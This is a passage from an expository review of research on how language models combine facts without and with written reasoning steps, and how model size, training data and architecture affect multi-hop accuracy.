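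These results are compatible with the older finding on GPT-3, because the tests differed. Press and colleagues asked full questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, while Khandelwal and Pavlick gave bare pairs of inputs and outputs, with ten solved examples in the prompt, and included arithmetic and translation. Across 18 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations whose parts it got right. Famous facts seem to be easier to combine. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris. The models answered nearly every single-fact question correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. That is a gap of roughly 40%, compared with the 72% that Khandelwal and Pavlick found at a similar size. The typical mistake was to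 give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

The reasoning models in the table differ because they could write up to 2,000 tokens of working before answering, so they didn't have to keep the bridge in the network. Their gap shrank but didn't close. Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to say why o4-mini improved so much, since OpenAI discloses little about it and the model may use external tools.

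### Harder questions and stronger models

A model can answer a two-fact question by a shortcut. If it has often read "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States", it may correctly name the host country of the Summer Olympics held in the year of Johansson's birth without working out that the year was 1984. Yang and colleagues later removed questions open to this shortcut and tested 41 models on the rest. When the intermediate answer was a country, the best models combined more than 80% of the pairs of facts they knew. When it was a year, they combined only about 6%, so an average over both kinds of question would poorly reflect performance on either.

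The test in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) consists mostly of the harder kind of question, where the bridge is a number, and the model must answer immediately. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium (43, so 1943). The facts are so unrelated that probably no text has combined them, and always guessing the most common answer scores below 5%.

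When the models had to answer without reasoning first, GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-fact questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-fact questions they scored 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and on four-fact questions every model was at or near chance. Missing knowledge explains little of the failure. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 under this condition, but it knew 99.7% of the single facts and got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason first.

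Greenblatt got the higher scores for Opus 4 and Gemini by putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers carry no useful information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it answers. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on questions combining two facts and from 18% to 34% on questions combining three. Extra computation can therefore partly substitute for a larger or better-trained network. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it by other means. Greenblatt estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the Gemini scores.

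A second set of Greenblatt's questions shows that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 can recall and add two numbers fairly easily but have much more trouble using the sum to look up another fact. When the models had to add two remembered numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, Gemini answered 89.0% correctly and Opus 85.7%. When they also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Gemini fell to 36.0% and Opus to 7.3%.

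When Greenblatt put the facts for each hop in tables in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-fact question correctly and more than 75% of the four-fact ones. Greenblatt notes that this version only requires exact text matching, but the result suggests that strong models struggle mostly with looking up successive facts in their own parameters.

Small base models cannot reliably combine two facts even when the input states both. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pre-trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters, including Transformers (the standard design for language models) and alternatives that need less computation. Each two-fact question listed three birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". Guessing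 among the three years gives 33% accuracy. When the input contained no unrelated text, every design could repeat a stated birth year at least 99% of the time, but none reliably beat guessing on the two-fact version. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers did best, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

Only models of the largest size scored above chance, as expected if the skill were just starting to appear at around 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn it, but that a model large enough for two hops would probably still fail at three. Each 8-billion-parameter run costs about $100,000, so few researchers can test this.

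### Finding the bridge and using it

Yang and colleagues took the two halves of the task apart inside three sizes of LLaMA-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. The researchers passed the hidden state x at a given layer through the model's final output step, as if the network ended there, and read off the probability of the first token of the bridge's name:

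recall(x) = log (probability of "Stevie" if the network stopped at this layer)

The test of the first hop changes the prompt so that it no longer points to Stevie Wonder, either by naming another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or by changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out who sang "Superstition", its recall of Stevie Wonder should be higher with the original wording more than half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

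For the second hop, they compared two sets of predictions, one for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and one for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With p₂ and p₁ as the two probability distributions over the next token and H as their cross-entropy, a standard measure of mismatch:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

The consistency score is higher when the model responds more similarly to the two prompts. The researchers moved the hidden state x in the direction that increases recall of the bridge, to x + α∇recall(x), and checked whether consistency rose for a tiny α. If it did, the model was using the bridge to find the mother. By chance, consistency would again rise half the time.

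| Share of prompts at the best layer | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original song raises recall of the bridge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Original relation raises recall of the bridge | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| More recall brings the answers closer together | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

Larger models were better at finding the bridge, with most of the improvement between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but they were no better at using it. With 7 billion parameters, 18 of the 52 question types showed strong evidence of the first hop when the song changed (a share above 0.8), and with 70 billion, 34 did. The number of types with strong evidence of the second hop fell from ten to five. Yang and colleagues suggest that this difference is why the gap stayed constant in GPT-3.

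The second-hop result, which stays flat as models grow, has another possible explanation. The test measures whether slightly stronger recall of the bridge entity would help, and a large model that already recalls Stevie Wonder strongly may gain nothing from it. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore use the bridge well and still score near chance. The first-hop test doesn't have this problem, so the evidence that recall improves with size is stronger than the evidence that use doesn't. Yang and colleagues also note that they followed only one possible route through the network and tracked changes at one layer at a time, so the models' true ability may be greater than measured.

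Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of such other routes when they read the layers of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 in a similar way, on questions it answered correctly. When the model gave the Spanish for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite showed up in the middle layers, as it should if the model takes two steps. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared, and the model seemed to go straight from film to year. Stepwise processing was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). The model was more likely to take the direct route where a single fixed shift in its numerical representations leads from inputs to answers (r² = 0.65).

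Some of the gap's shrinkage with model size could come from larger models storing more direct associations between films and years, without getting better at joining facts. The gap would also shrink if they did get better at joining facts, which is a reason to trust questions like Greenblatt's, whose combinations are too odd to have been stored.

### Models trained from scratch on known facts

Nobody can fully check what a commercial model was trained on, so several groups have trained small models on invented facts. These groups know which facts the training data contained, how often each appeared, and whether the data ever combined them.

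Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and so on, plus one friend and one enemy. They split the people into two groups. For the held-out group, the training text contained only single facts. For the exposed group, it could also contain combinations, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers then trained GPT-2 models of three sizes and fine-tuned them on questions about exposed people, including two-fact questions. These are the shares of correct answers about held-out people:

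| Parameters (millions) | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 354 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 774 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A model six times larger did no better, although it had learned nearly all the facts. Changing the training text helped. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding material on the exposed people, in sentences or in bare database entries, with the bridge named or left out. Naming the bridge every time left two-fact accuracy at 0.02. Leaving it out raised accuracy to 0.54 with sentences and 0.71 with database entries, and the best mixture of formats reached 0.76. Accuracy for the held-out people did not rise above 0.02 with any format, and no format produced three-fact answers, even for exposed people.

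Karmim and colleagues conclude that models must see combinations of facts in pre-training and that no number of parameters can replace this exposure. The experiment supports this for the people and model sizes it covers. The exposed group's success doesn't show a general skill either, since the researchers think the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. But 774 million parameters is small, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on questions about technetium and Nobel Prizes, which shows that some much larger models can combine facts that nobody is likely to have combined for them. The difference may be that facts in real text appear in many contexts, which the fictional biographies were designed to prevent.

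Given enough examples, even a small model can learn to combine facts it has not seen together. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 on facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert" and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They tested it on questions they had left out, which used new combinations of the same facts. It reached 100% on two, three and four facts, but the number of training questions it needed grew steeply. This table shows the smallest amount that gave at least 80% accuracy, as a multiple of the two-fact training set:

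| Facts per question | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 100 |

The two-fact set for the larger world has 20,000 questions, so learning four-fact questions took about two million. More were needed because the number of possible relation chains rises from 20² = 400 for two facts to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, the model learned four-fact questions from the basic 20,000. Teaching the easier questions first also considerably cut the number of questions needed, though it still grew with the number of facts.

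Size does matter here, through depth. The trained model found each bridge entity in a higher layer than the one before, and Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound suggesting that the number of layers must grow in proportion to the number of facts being combined. A shallow network with very wide layers would not have enough layers for the later lookups, however many parameters it had. Large models are usually both deeper and wider than small ones, so comparisons across model families can't show which of the two helps.

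### A parameter budget

In *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how large a model has to be before more parameters stop helping it combine facts without writing the steps. They trained Llama-style models on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. The graphs have hidden rules that allow many facts to be inferred from others. For example, if A is B's father and B is C's father, then A is C's grandfather. The researchers left out some facts that follow from the rest and asked the model to pick the missing entity from ten options. They replaced all names with random numbers so the model couldn't draw on what a name suggests.

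On a real graph of 310,116 facts from the Freebase database, larger models fitted the training facts more closely, but loss on facts left out of training first fell with model size and then rose. The first version of the paper concluded that too many parameters can impair reasoning because the model memorises too much.

The revised version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2026), makes a weaker claim. A model that trains for too long can start to overfit, which means that it gets better on the training facts and worse on new ones. The revision therefore takes each model at the best moment in its training instead of after a fixed number of steps. On that basis it defines the optimal size of a model for a graph G:

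N*(G) = the smallest N whose best loss on new facts is within ε of the best loss at any size

Here ε is a small tolerance for noise. In the later version, larger models can match the optimum, but they don't need to be that large, and they may overfit if training goes on too long. The first version made the stronger claim that larger models do worse, which the later version dropped.

The optimal model size increases with the number of facts, entities and kinds of relation in the data, but not with the number of inference rules. Wang and colleagues measure the graph's difficulty with what they call graph search entropy, the uncertainty in bits about the next stop when moving through the graph. The optimal size grows linearly with this entropy. The first version of the paper gives the slope as about 124 extra parameters per bit, and the revision gives the equivalent limit of about 0.008 bits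 per parameter.

The law is hard to apply to ordinary language models. The trend was clean only when names were random numbers, and it was noisier when the researchers wrote the same facts as English sentences. The small models also saw each fact many times, about 30 in the Freebase experiment. Wang and colleagues defend this by noting that well-known facts, such as Michelle Obama's marriage, also appear many times in a web-sized corpus. Most facts do not, however. Real text also contains far more knowledge than one graph. If its entropy is large enough, today's models are still below their minimal budget, and the law would predict that larger models do better.

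### Why a model that knows both facts still fails

The gap treats a fact as known if the model gets it right once. The model may have been lucky, or may know the fact only in one wording. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tightened the measure with what they call a double gate. For a question such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first, the model must pass two checks before the combined question counts:

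1. It gives the right date for each invention in several different wordings.
2. It answers each sub-question correctly on its own.

The residual failure is the share of combined questions that the model still gets wrong. The researchers tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about dates and the order of events. For base models, fewer than 15% of the facts were stable, and fewer than five questions passed the gate at any chain length.

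Three models with further training held 88% to 90% of their facts stably but differed widely in residual failure on two-fact questions. Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers, failed none of 17. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on human feedback, failed 3 of 25, or 12%. DeepHermes-3, trained to imitate written reasoning, failed 9 of 19, or 47%. Chance could explain the difference between none and three, but is unlikely to explain the difference between none and nine. The models are about the same size, so training must account for most of that difference. In a controlled experiment that supports this, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further on combined questions. Its failure rate on four-fact questions fell by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the stability of its facts changed by one to three points.

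The double gate also casts some doubt on the finding that the gap shrinks in larger models. If small base models know few facts reliably, some of their apparent failures to combine facts are failures to recall them, and the gap would shrink with size simply because larger models know facts better. For the models that Yu and colleagues could measure, dropping the stability check raised the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 points, well short of Llama 3's 33-point drop. But those models' facts were mostly stable, and the effect on a 1-billion-parameter base model could be much larger. Running the double gate on one family of models across sizes would settle this.

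A model may still fail to combine stable facts because of where it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned on invented facts, failed to combine two of them but could succeed when one fact was natural. GPT-4o had this difficulty despite presumably being much larger.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the problem to the second fact. They trained an eight-layer model on symbolic facts and let only some of those facts appear in two-fact examples. The rest it saw only alone. Then they tested all four mixtures:

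| First fact | Second fact | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Learned perfectly |
| Seen only alone | Seen in combinations | Learned later in training |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance |

The order of the layers explains this. When asked directly for Stevie Wonder's mother, a model of this kind finds "Lula" in its lower layers, and the upper layers only pass the answer on to the output. When asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it uses the lower layers to find Stevie Wonder, so the upper layers have to look up his mother. The upper layers never looked up that fact during training, because the lower layers always found it first. The fact is therefore stored in layers that the computation has already passed.

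There are two remedies, and neither needs a larger model. In the first, Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so the model runs the same layers twice and finds every fact again on the second pass. This model learned all four mixtures, with fewer separate parameters than before.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard design and changed the training examples. They repeated each single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front, so that it sat where the second fact of a two-fact question would sit. Their model then combined facts that it had seen only alone. This qualifies Karmim and colleagues' conclusion, since a fact need not appear in a combined example as long as it appears in the right position. The model still needed combined examples of other facts, and it learned no combinations when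 Venuto and Venuto removed them all. It also failed when they used the new format only for the facts that had appeared alone, so it seems to need some facts in both forms to connect the two. Their main experiment has 200 entities and 20 relations, and they expect the method to need changes before it works on natural language.

Allen-Zhu similarly advises adding simple two-fact examples to the pre-training text of full-sized models well before the first trillion tokens, so that the network prepares to combine facts while it is still learning them.

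## Where larger models gain in written chains of steps

A model that writes out its steps can read each intermediate result back from its own text instead of carrying it through its layers. Writing them out turns a multi-step problem into a series of single-step problems. This helps only if the model can do the individual steps, and larger models can do far more of them.

### What writing the steps changes

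Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models the same solved problems either with only the answers or with the working written out. The models then solved new problems in the format they had been shown, with no further training. These are the percentages PaLM got right on three kinds of arithmetic word problem. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems, most of which take several steps.

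| PaLM parameters (billions) | One operation, direct answer | One operation, written steps | Several operations, direct answer | Several operations, written steps | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41.8 | 46.6 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 62 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 7.3 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| 540 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 94.7 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 53 points on GSM8K when models wrote out their steps and 13 points when they answered directly. On problems with one operation, writing out the steps made little difference at any size.

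A rough calculation suggests that larger PaLM models do better on longer problems because they get single operations right more often. If a problem with several operations took two steps, and the model got each step right as often as it solves a one-operation problem, it would solve 22%, 73% and 89% of such problems at the three sizes. With written steps, PaLM actually solved 16%, 74% and 95%, roughly as predicted. With direct answers, the 62-billion-parameter model solved only 7% of them, although it got 88% of single operations right.

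Wei and colleagues tested seven small models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and all seven did worse on GSM8K when they wrote out steps. These losses were small because none of the models scored above 5% either way. The loss was larger on AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options. A 420-million-parameter model from LaMDA, another Google family, fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. Bad reasoning alone can't explain a score that low. Small models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could read, so part of the harm came from failing to finish.

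Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out steps helps only at around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results, written steps tripled PaLM's GSM8K score at 62 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained a little on the other four sets of problems.

They also tested whether the steps themselves mattered or only the extra room to compute. On GSM8K, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with written steps. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering, 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer, and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation. The gain therefore came from sentences the model wrote before answering and could then use. Filler did help Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's tests of unwritten reasoning, so later models may have learned to use filler in a way LaMDA could not.

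### Which mistakes disappear

To see why size helped, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM and sorted them by type of reasoning error. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, in 18 it had left out one step, and 7 had other faults, such as invented facts or endless repetition. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed a substantial portion of the errors in all three groups. The two models' scores on all of GSM8K imply that the larger one solved at least 38% of the problems the smaller one got wrong.

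Three of the examples show what the larger model did differently:

- A grocery bill has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. The smaller model forgot the tip.
- Someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24 pieces. The larger one first converted the wire to 48 inches and got 8.
- A ship sails for three hours at 10 miles per hour and returns at 6. The smaller model multiplied the three hours by the return speed and gave 18 as the time. The larger one worked out the distance, 30 miles, and divided it by 6.

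In the terms used for reasoning trees, the first error is a missing premise, and the third joins two facts that don't belong together. The error in the wire problem is harder to classify. Wei and colleagues counted it as a misunderstanding, but the model had also skipped a step, the conversion from feet to inches. Because the categories overlap and there are only 45 cases, the analysis can show that larger models make fewer errors of each kind, but it can hardly show which kind decreases fastest.

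Larger models clearly make fewer calculation errors. The researchers had a program redo the arithmetic in the written steps while leaving the reasoning unchanged. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easy word problems, this raised accuracy by 24 points for the 20-billion-parameter UL2, 11 for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, and less than half a point for GPT-3 at 175 billion and PaLM at 540 billion. The gain shrinks steeply with size, though the models also differ in training. On the harder problems of GSM8K, the program added at most four points for any of these models, so most of the errors there were errors of reasoning.

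Of 50 correct GSM8K solutions from the largest LaMDA model, all but one or two had sound reasoning. Wei and colleagues caution that this is because a free-form number is hard to get right by chance. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, their models were much more likely to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

### Choosing premises and drawing the conclusion

Size helped less on logic problems, where the model often has to find the relevant premises among many, than on arithmetic problems, which mostly state only the numbers needed. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) tested DeepMind's Gopher models on 50 logic tasks, with five solved examples each, and had the models answer directly. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose with size much more slowly than on 56 other language tasks. On the 38 logic tasks with multiple-choice answers, the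 largest model, with 280 billion parameters, averaged only 13.6% above chance.

Scores varied by task in ways the average doesn't show. The models did well when they only had to judge whether a simple statement followed from another, even with negations. Scores dropped when the text contained irrelevant facts, when the models had to recall the facts themselves, and when the question needed more steps.

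Creswell and colleagues took this as a reason to split each step into two jobs. They used the same language model for both:

1. **Selection.** The model receives the text and the question. It scores every fact in the text by how likely it would be to write that fact next, and the program takes the most likely one. This repeats until there are enough premises for one step.
2. **Inference.** The model receives only the chosen premises, without the question, and writes what follows from them.
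3. **Update.** The program adds the new statement to the text, and the cycle starts again.

If C(t) is the set of facts available at step t and f(t) is the newly inferred one, then

C(t + 1) = C(t) ∪ {f(t)}

For the question "What is Emily afraid of?", the selection step should pick "Emily is a wolf" and "wolves are afraid of mice" from a list that also covers what sheep and cats fear. The inference step then writes "Emily is afraid of mice". During selection, the model scores the facts instead of writing them, so it can't make up premises, as it often did when the researchers let it write freely. Hiding the question during inference keeps the model from jumping to an answer that the premises don't support. Hong and colleagues used similar safeguards in METGEN's modules.

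On ten of the tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher model used this way scored almost three times as high as when it answered directly and almost twice as high as with ordinary written steps. It often beat the 280-billion-parameter model, whether or not that model wrote its steps. It helped that all ten tasks supply the facts needed and that the program runs a fixed number of cycles, so the model doesn't have to judge when it has finished. Even so, dividing the work differently often made up for a 40-fold difference in size.

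Creswell and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues to justify their method, arguing that ordinary written steps are often wrong even when the answer is right. This overstates the evidence for arithmetic, where one or two solutions in 50 were bad.

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, generated proofs about made-up creatures so that a program could check every step. Suppose the text says that Max is a wumpus, that every wumpus is a jompus, that every wumpus is a dumpus, and that every jompus is loud. To prove that Max is loud, the model should conclude that Max is a jompus. "Max is a dumpus" is also a valid step, but it doesn't help prove that Max is loud. The GPT-3 models they tested were good at making valid steps, even about creatures that don't exist. But the models had trouble choosing between valid steps, and after choosing the wrong one they did not explore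 the alternatives systematically. This matches Creswell and colleagues' finding that models handle a simple inference but do worse when they also have to pick the facts for it.

This may have partly reversed in newer models, since the formal proofs that Arkoudas and Batzoglou checked often failed on details despite a good plan. But small mistakes matter more in strict notation, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

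### Facts scattered through a text

Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, tried to separate the ability to find facts from the ability to combine them in four models that run on a single powerful computer. In each problem, the model reads documents about a fictional person or company and has 50 guesses to work out a hidden string, modelled on the way people choose passwords. For example, one string joins a relative's name to their year of birth, which appear in different places.

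Steele and Katz had each model do the job alone, with written steps, and then as a team of three copies. One copy extracts facts, a second suggests how the string might be built, and a third writes the guesses. Failed guesses go back to the second copy, for up to three rounds. The table shows the number of successes in 15 attempts. They give no extraction score for DeepSeek-V2.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Relevant facts found (%) | Solved alone | Solved as a team |
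|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 92 | 5 | 12 |
| Mixtral | 47 (12 active) | 89 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 2 | 13 | 82 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 16 (2.4 active) | – | 0 | 4 |

All three models with an extraction score found most of the facts, yet Llama 2 solved almost nothing. Steele and Katz conclude that the bottleneck is combining the information. That is probably right but incomplete, because the documents don't reveal the rule for building the string, a difficulty most reasoning tests lack. A model that has found the name and the year, and knows that they belong together, still has to guess that the string is one followed by the other.

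The effect of size is much less clear. Steele and Katz argue that Mixtral performs like a model with 12 billion parameters, the number it has active, rather than its full 47 billion. But Llama 2, the dense model closest to 12 billion at 13 billion parameters, solved 3 problems as a team, while Mixtral solved 8 and the smaller Llama 3 solved 12. Among the three models with 8 to 13 billion active parameters, team scores fall as active parameters rise. The model release evidently mattered more than the number of total or active parameters. Steele and Katz say that four models and 15 attempts per condition are too few for firm conclusions, and they call their estimate of a threshold near 50 billion active parameters highly speculative.

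The team result is more solid. Llama 3 went from 5 successes to 12 with the same parameters, though some of this gain comes from the extra rounds of guessing. Dividing the work hurt Mixtral on easy problems, where the needed facts appear together. It dropped from 13 successes alone to 3 as a team.

### Splitting accuracy into knowledge and reasoning

A larger model may solve more problems because it knows more or because it reasons better. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to measure the two separately. They asked each model every question twice. In "fast" mode the model answers at once. In "slow" mode it gives a first answer, then reasons in writing and may change it. They treat fast accuracy as a measure of knowledge and the difference as a measure of reasoning:

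reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

The gain has two parts. Thinking can correct a wrong first answer, or it can talk the model out of a right one, which the researchers call overthinking. With r_c as the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and r_o as the share of right ones that it abandons,

reasoning gain = r_c × (share wrong at first) − r_o × (share right at first)

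These are the results, in per cent, on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects from algebra to law. The last column, explained below, does not come from the study.

| Model | Fast | Slow | Gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Abandoned if re-guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 53.9 | 50.0 | −3.9 | 29.9 | 32.8 | 21 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 | 36.5 | 11.4 | 12 |
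| Qwen, 32 billion | 79.5 | 81.1 | 1.5 | 33.9 | 6.8 | 6 |
| QwQ, 32 billion | 77.7 | 85.6 | 7.9 | 54.6 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 35.1 | 35.1 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 | 46 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60.3 | 65.7 | 5.4 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 16 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 81.1 | 82.4 | 1.3 | 38.1 | 7.2 | 6 |

Knowledge, measured by fast accuracy, grew far more than the reasoning gain. From the smallest to the largest model, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points for Qwen and 46.0 for Llama, while the reasoning gain rose by 5.4 and 1.2. The gain peaked at the middle sizes, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and then shrank. Yang and colleagues present the same table in the preprint and the AAAI conference version, and draw the same conclusion about which part grew more.

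Yang and colleagues also conclude that size makes reasoning much more "prudent", because larger models abandon far fewer right answers, and only modestly more "intelligent", because they correct about the same share of wrong ones. The first half of that has a simpler explanation. Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer picks one of the four options at random, and picks again at random when it thinks again. Three guesses in four are wrong, so its lucky hits number a third of its wrong answers. It will lose three-quarters of those hits on the second try. If A is its fast accuracy, the share of right answers it abandons is

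(1 − A) / 4A

This figure, given in the last column of the table, is close to the real rate for every model except the two smallest, which abandon even more of their answers. Large models may therefore seem prudent mostly because they know more, so fewer of their right answers were lucky.

The method probably also undercounts reasoning in large models. Fast accuracy measures only knowledge if a model that answers at once does no reasoning, but larger models do some reasoning inside the network. Without writing out any steps, PaLM solved 42% of the problems with several operations at 540 billion parameters and 7% at 62 billion. On the mathematics questions of MMLU, written reasoning added 27.6 points for Qwen at 7 billion parameters and 13.9 at 32 billion. The larger Qwen probably gained less because it can do some of the steps internally that the smaller one has to write down, and the method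 counts those steps as knowledge.

There is also less left to correct when first answers are good, which is why the correction rate is a better guide than the gain. It rose by only four points across the Qwen sizes and by nine across the Llama ones. QwQ, which has had reasoning training, corrects 54.6% of its wrong first answers, 21 points more than the plain Qwen of the same size. (The table in both versions also splits QwQ's gain into 10.0 points from corrections and 10.0 lost to overthinking, which can't add up to a gain of 7.9. The rates imply about 12 and 4.)

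The benefit of written reasoning depends as much on the subject as on model size. Averaged over all 15 models in the study, written reasoning added 19 points in mathematics, 11.5 in physics and 8.6 in chemistry. It slightly lowered scores in history and political science, where longer reasoning can't supply facts the model doesn't know, such as the date a treaty was signed.

The 2022 finding that writing out steps hurts models below 10 billion parameters is also out of date. By 2025, only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters failed to gain on MMLU as a whole, and in mathematics even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen gained 22 points. Better training data and further training had greatly lowered the threshold in three years, so it does not depend on size alone.

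### What larger reasoning models do differently

Reasoning training now makes even small models write long solutions, so the relevant comparison is between small and large models that have both had it. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compares two such pairs: Qwen3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss with about 20 and 120 billion. On hard problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, the larger Qwen3 scored 65.8% and the smaller 59.4%, while the larger gpt-oss scored 66.9% and the smaller 59.5%. Making a model four to six times larger therefore raised the score by six or seven points.

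To find out where those points came from, Lin and Huang ran each model ten times on every question. They kept the questions that the larger model solved at least six more times than the smaller one, which left 115 for Qwen3 and 106 for gpt-oss. Gemini 3 Pro then compared a correct solution from the larger model with an incorrect one from the smaller and listed what the larger model had done better. Lin and Huang grouped the almost 4,000 short descriptions by similarity of meaning, and GPT-5.2 named the groups.

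The most common theme was "constraint-guided reasoning". The larger model identifies early which conditions any answer must satisfy, including those the problem doesn't state, and uses them to discard candidates and check intermediate results. These conditions might be balances and conserved totals in chemistry, or bounds and repeating remainders in mathematics. The smaller model more often tries possibilities one after another. The advantage was plainer in programming, where the larger models tracked every variable as the program ran and produced output in exactly the required form.

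Gemini also marked where each wrong solution first failed, on a five-stage scale from reading the question to writing down the answer. Most of the consistent failures happened in turning the problem into a mathematical form or carrying out the work, and few came from misreading. In 2022, misunderstanding the question was the largest category of PaLM's errors on much easier problems. The scales and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that small models have mostly caught up on understanding what a problem asks.

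However, "constraint-guided reasoning" is a broad label, and the study's design favoured finding something like it. The prompt told Gemini which model was right and asked for two to five reasons why it succeeded, phrased as general skills in at most ten words. Gemini could not answer that the larger model had merely avoided a slip. The researchers analysed only questions that the larger model clearly won, so the results don't show whether the smaller model uses constraints just as well on the questions it solves. Good solutions to competition problems nearly always use constraints. The label may therefore describe the difference between right and wrong solutions, regardless of model size.

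Reasoning graphs offer a way to compare models that doesn't depend on which one performed better. In Lee and colleagues' graphs, the reasoning-trained QwQ and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same structure. If larger models worked in a different way, their solutions should be structured differently.

Both findings can be true. Lee and colleagues' labels mark a piece of text as a plan, a check or an inference, so a check against a well-chosen bound gets the same label as a check that tests nothing important. Two solutions can therefore have the same labelled structure even if only one contains the condition that rules out the wrong answers.

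## Long chains, reliability and the limits of size

Most of the tests described so far need only a handful of steps. A mathematical proof or a computer program can need hundreds, and one wrong step may ruin the result. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Its chance of getting a chain of n steps right is then

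accuracy = pⁿ

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
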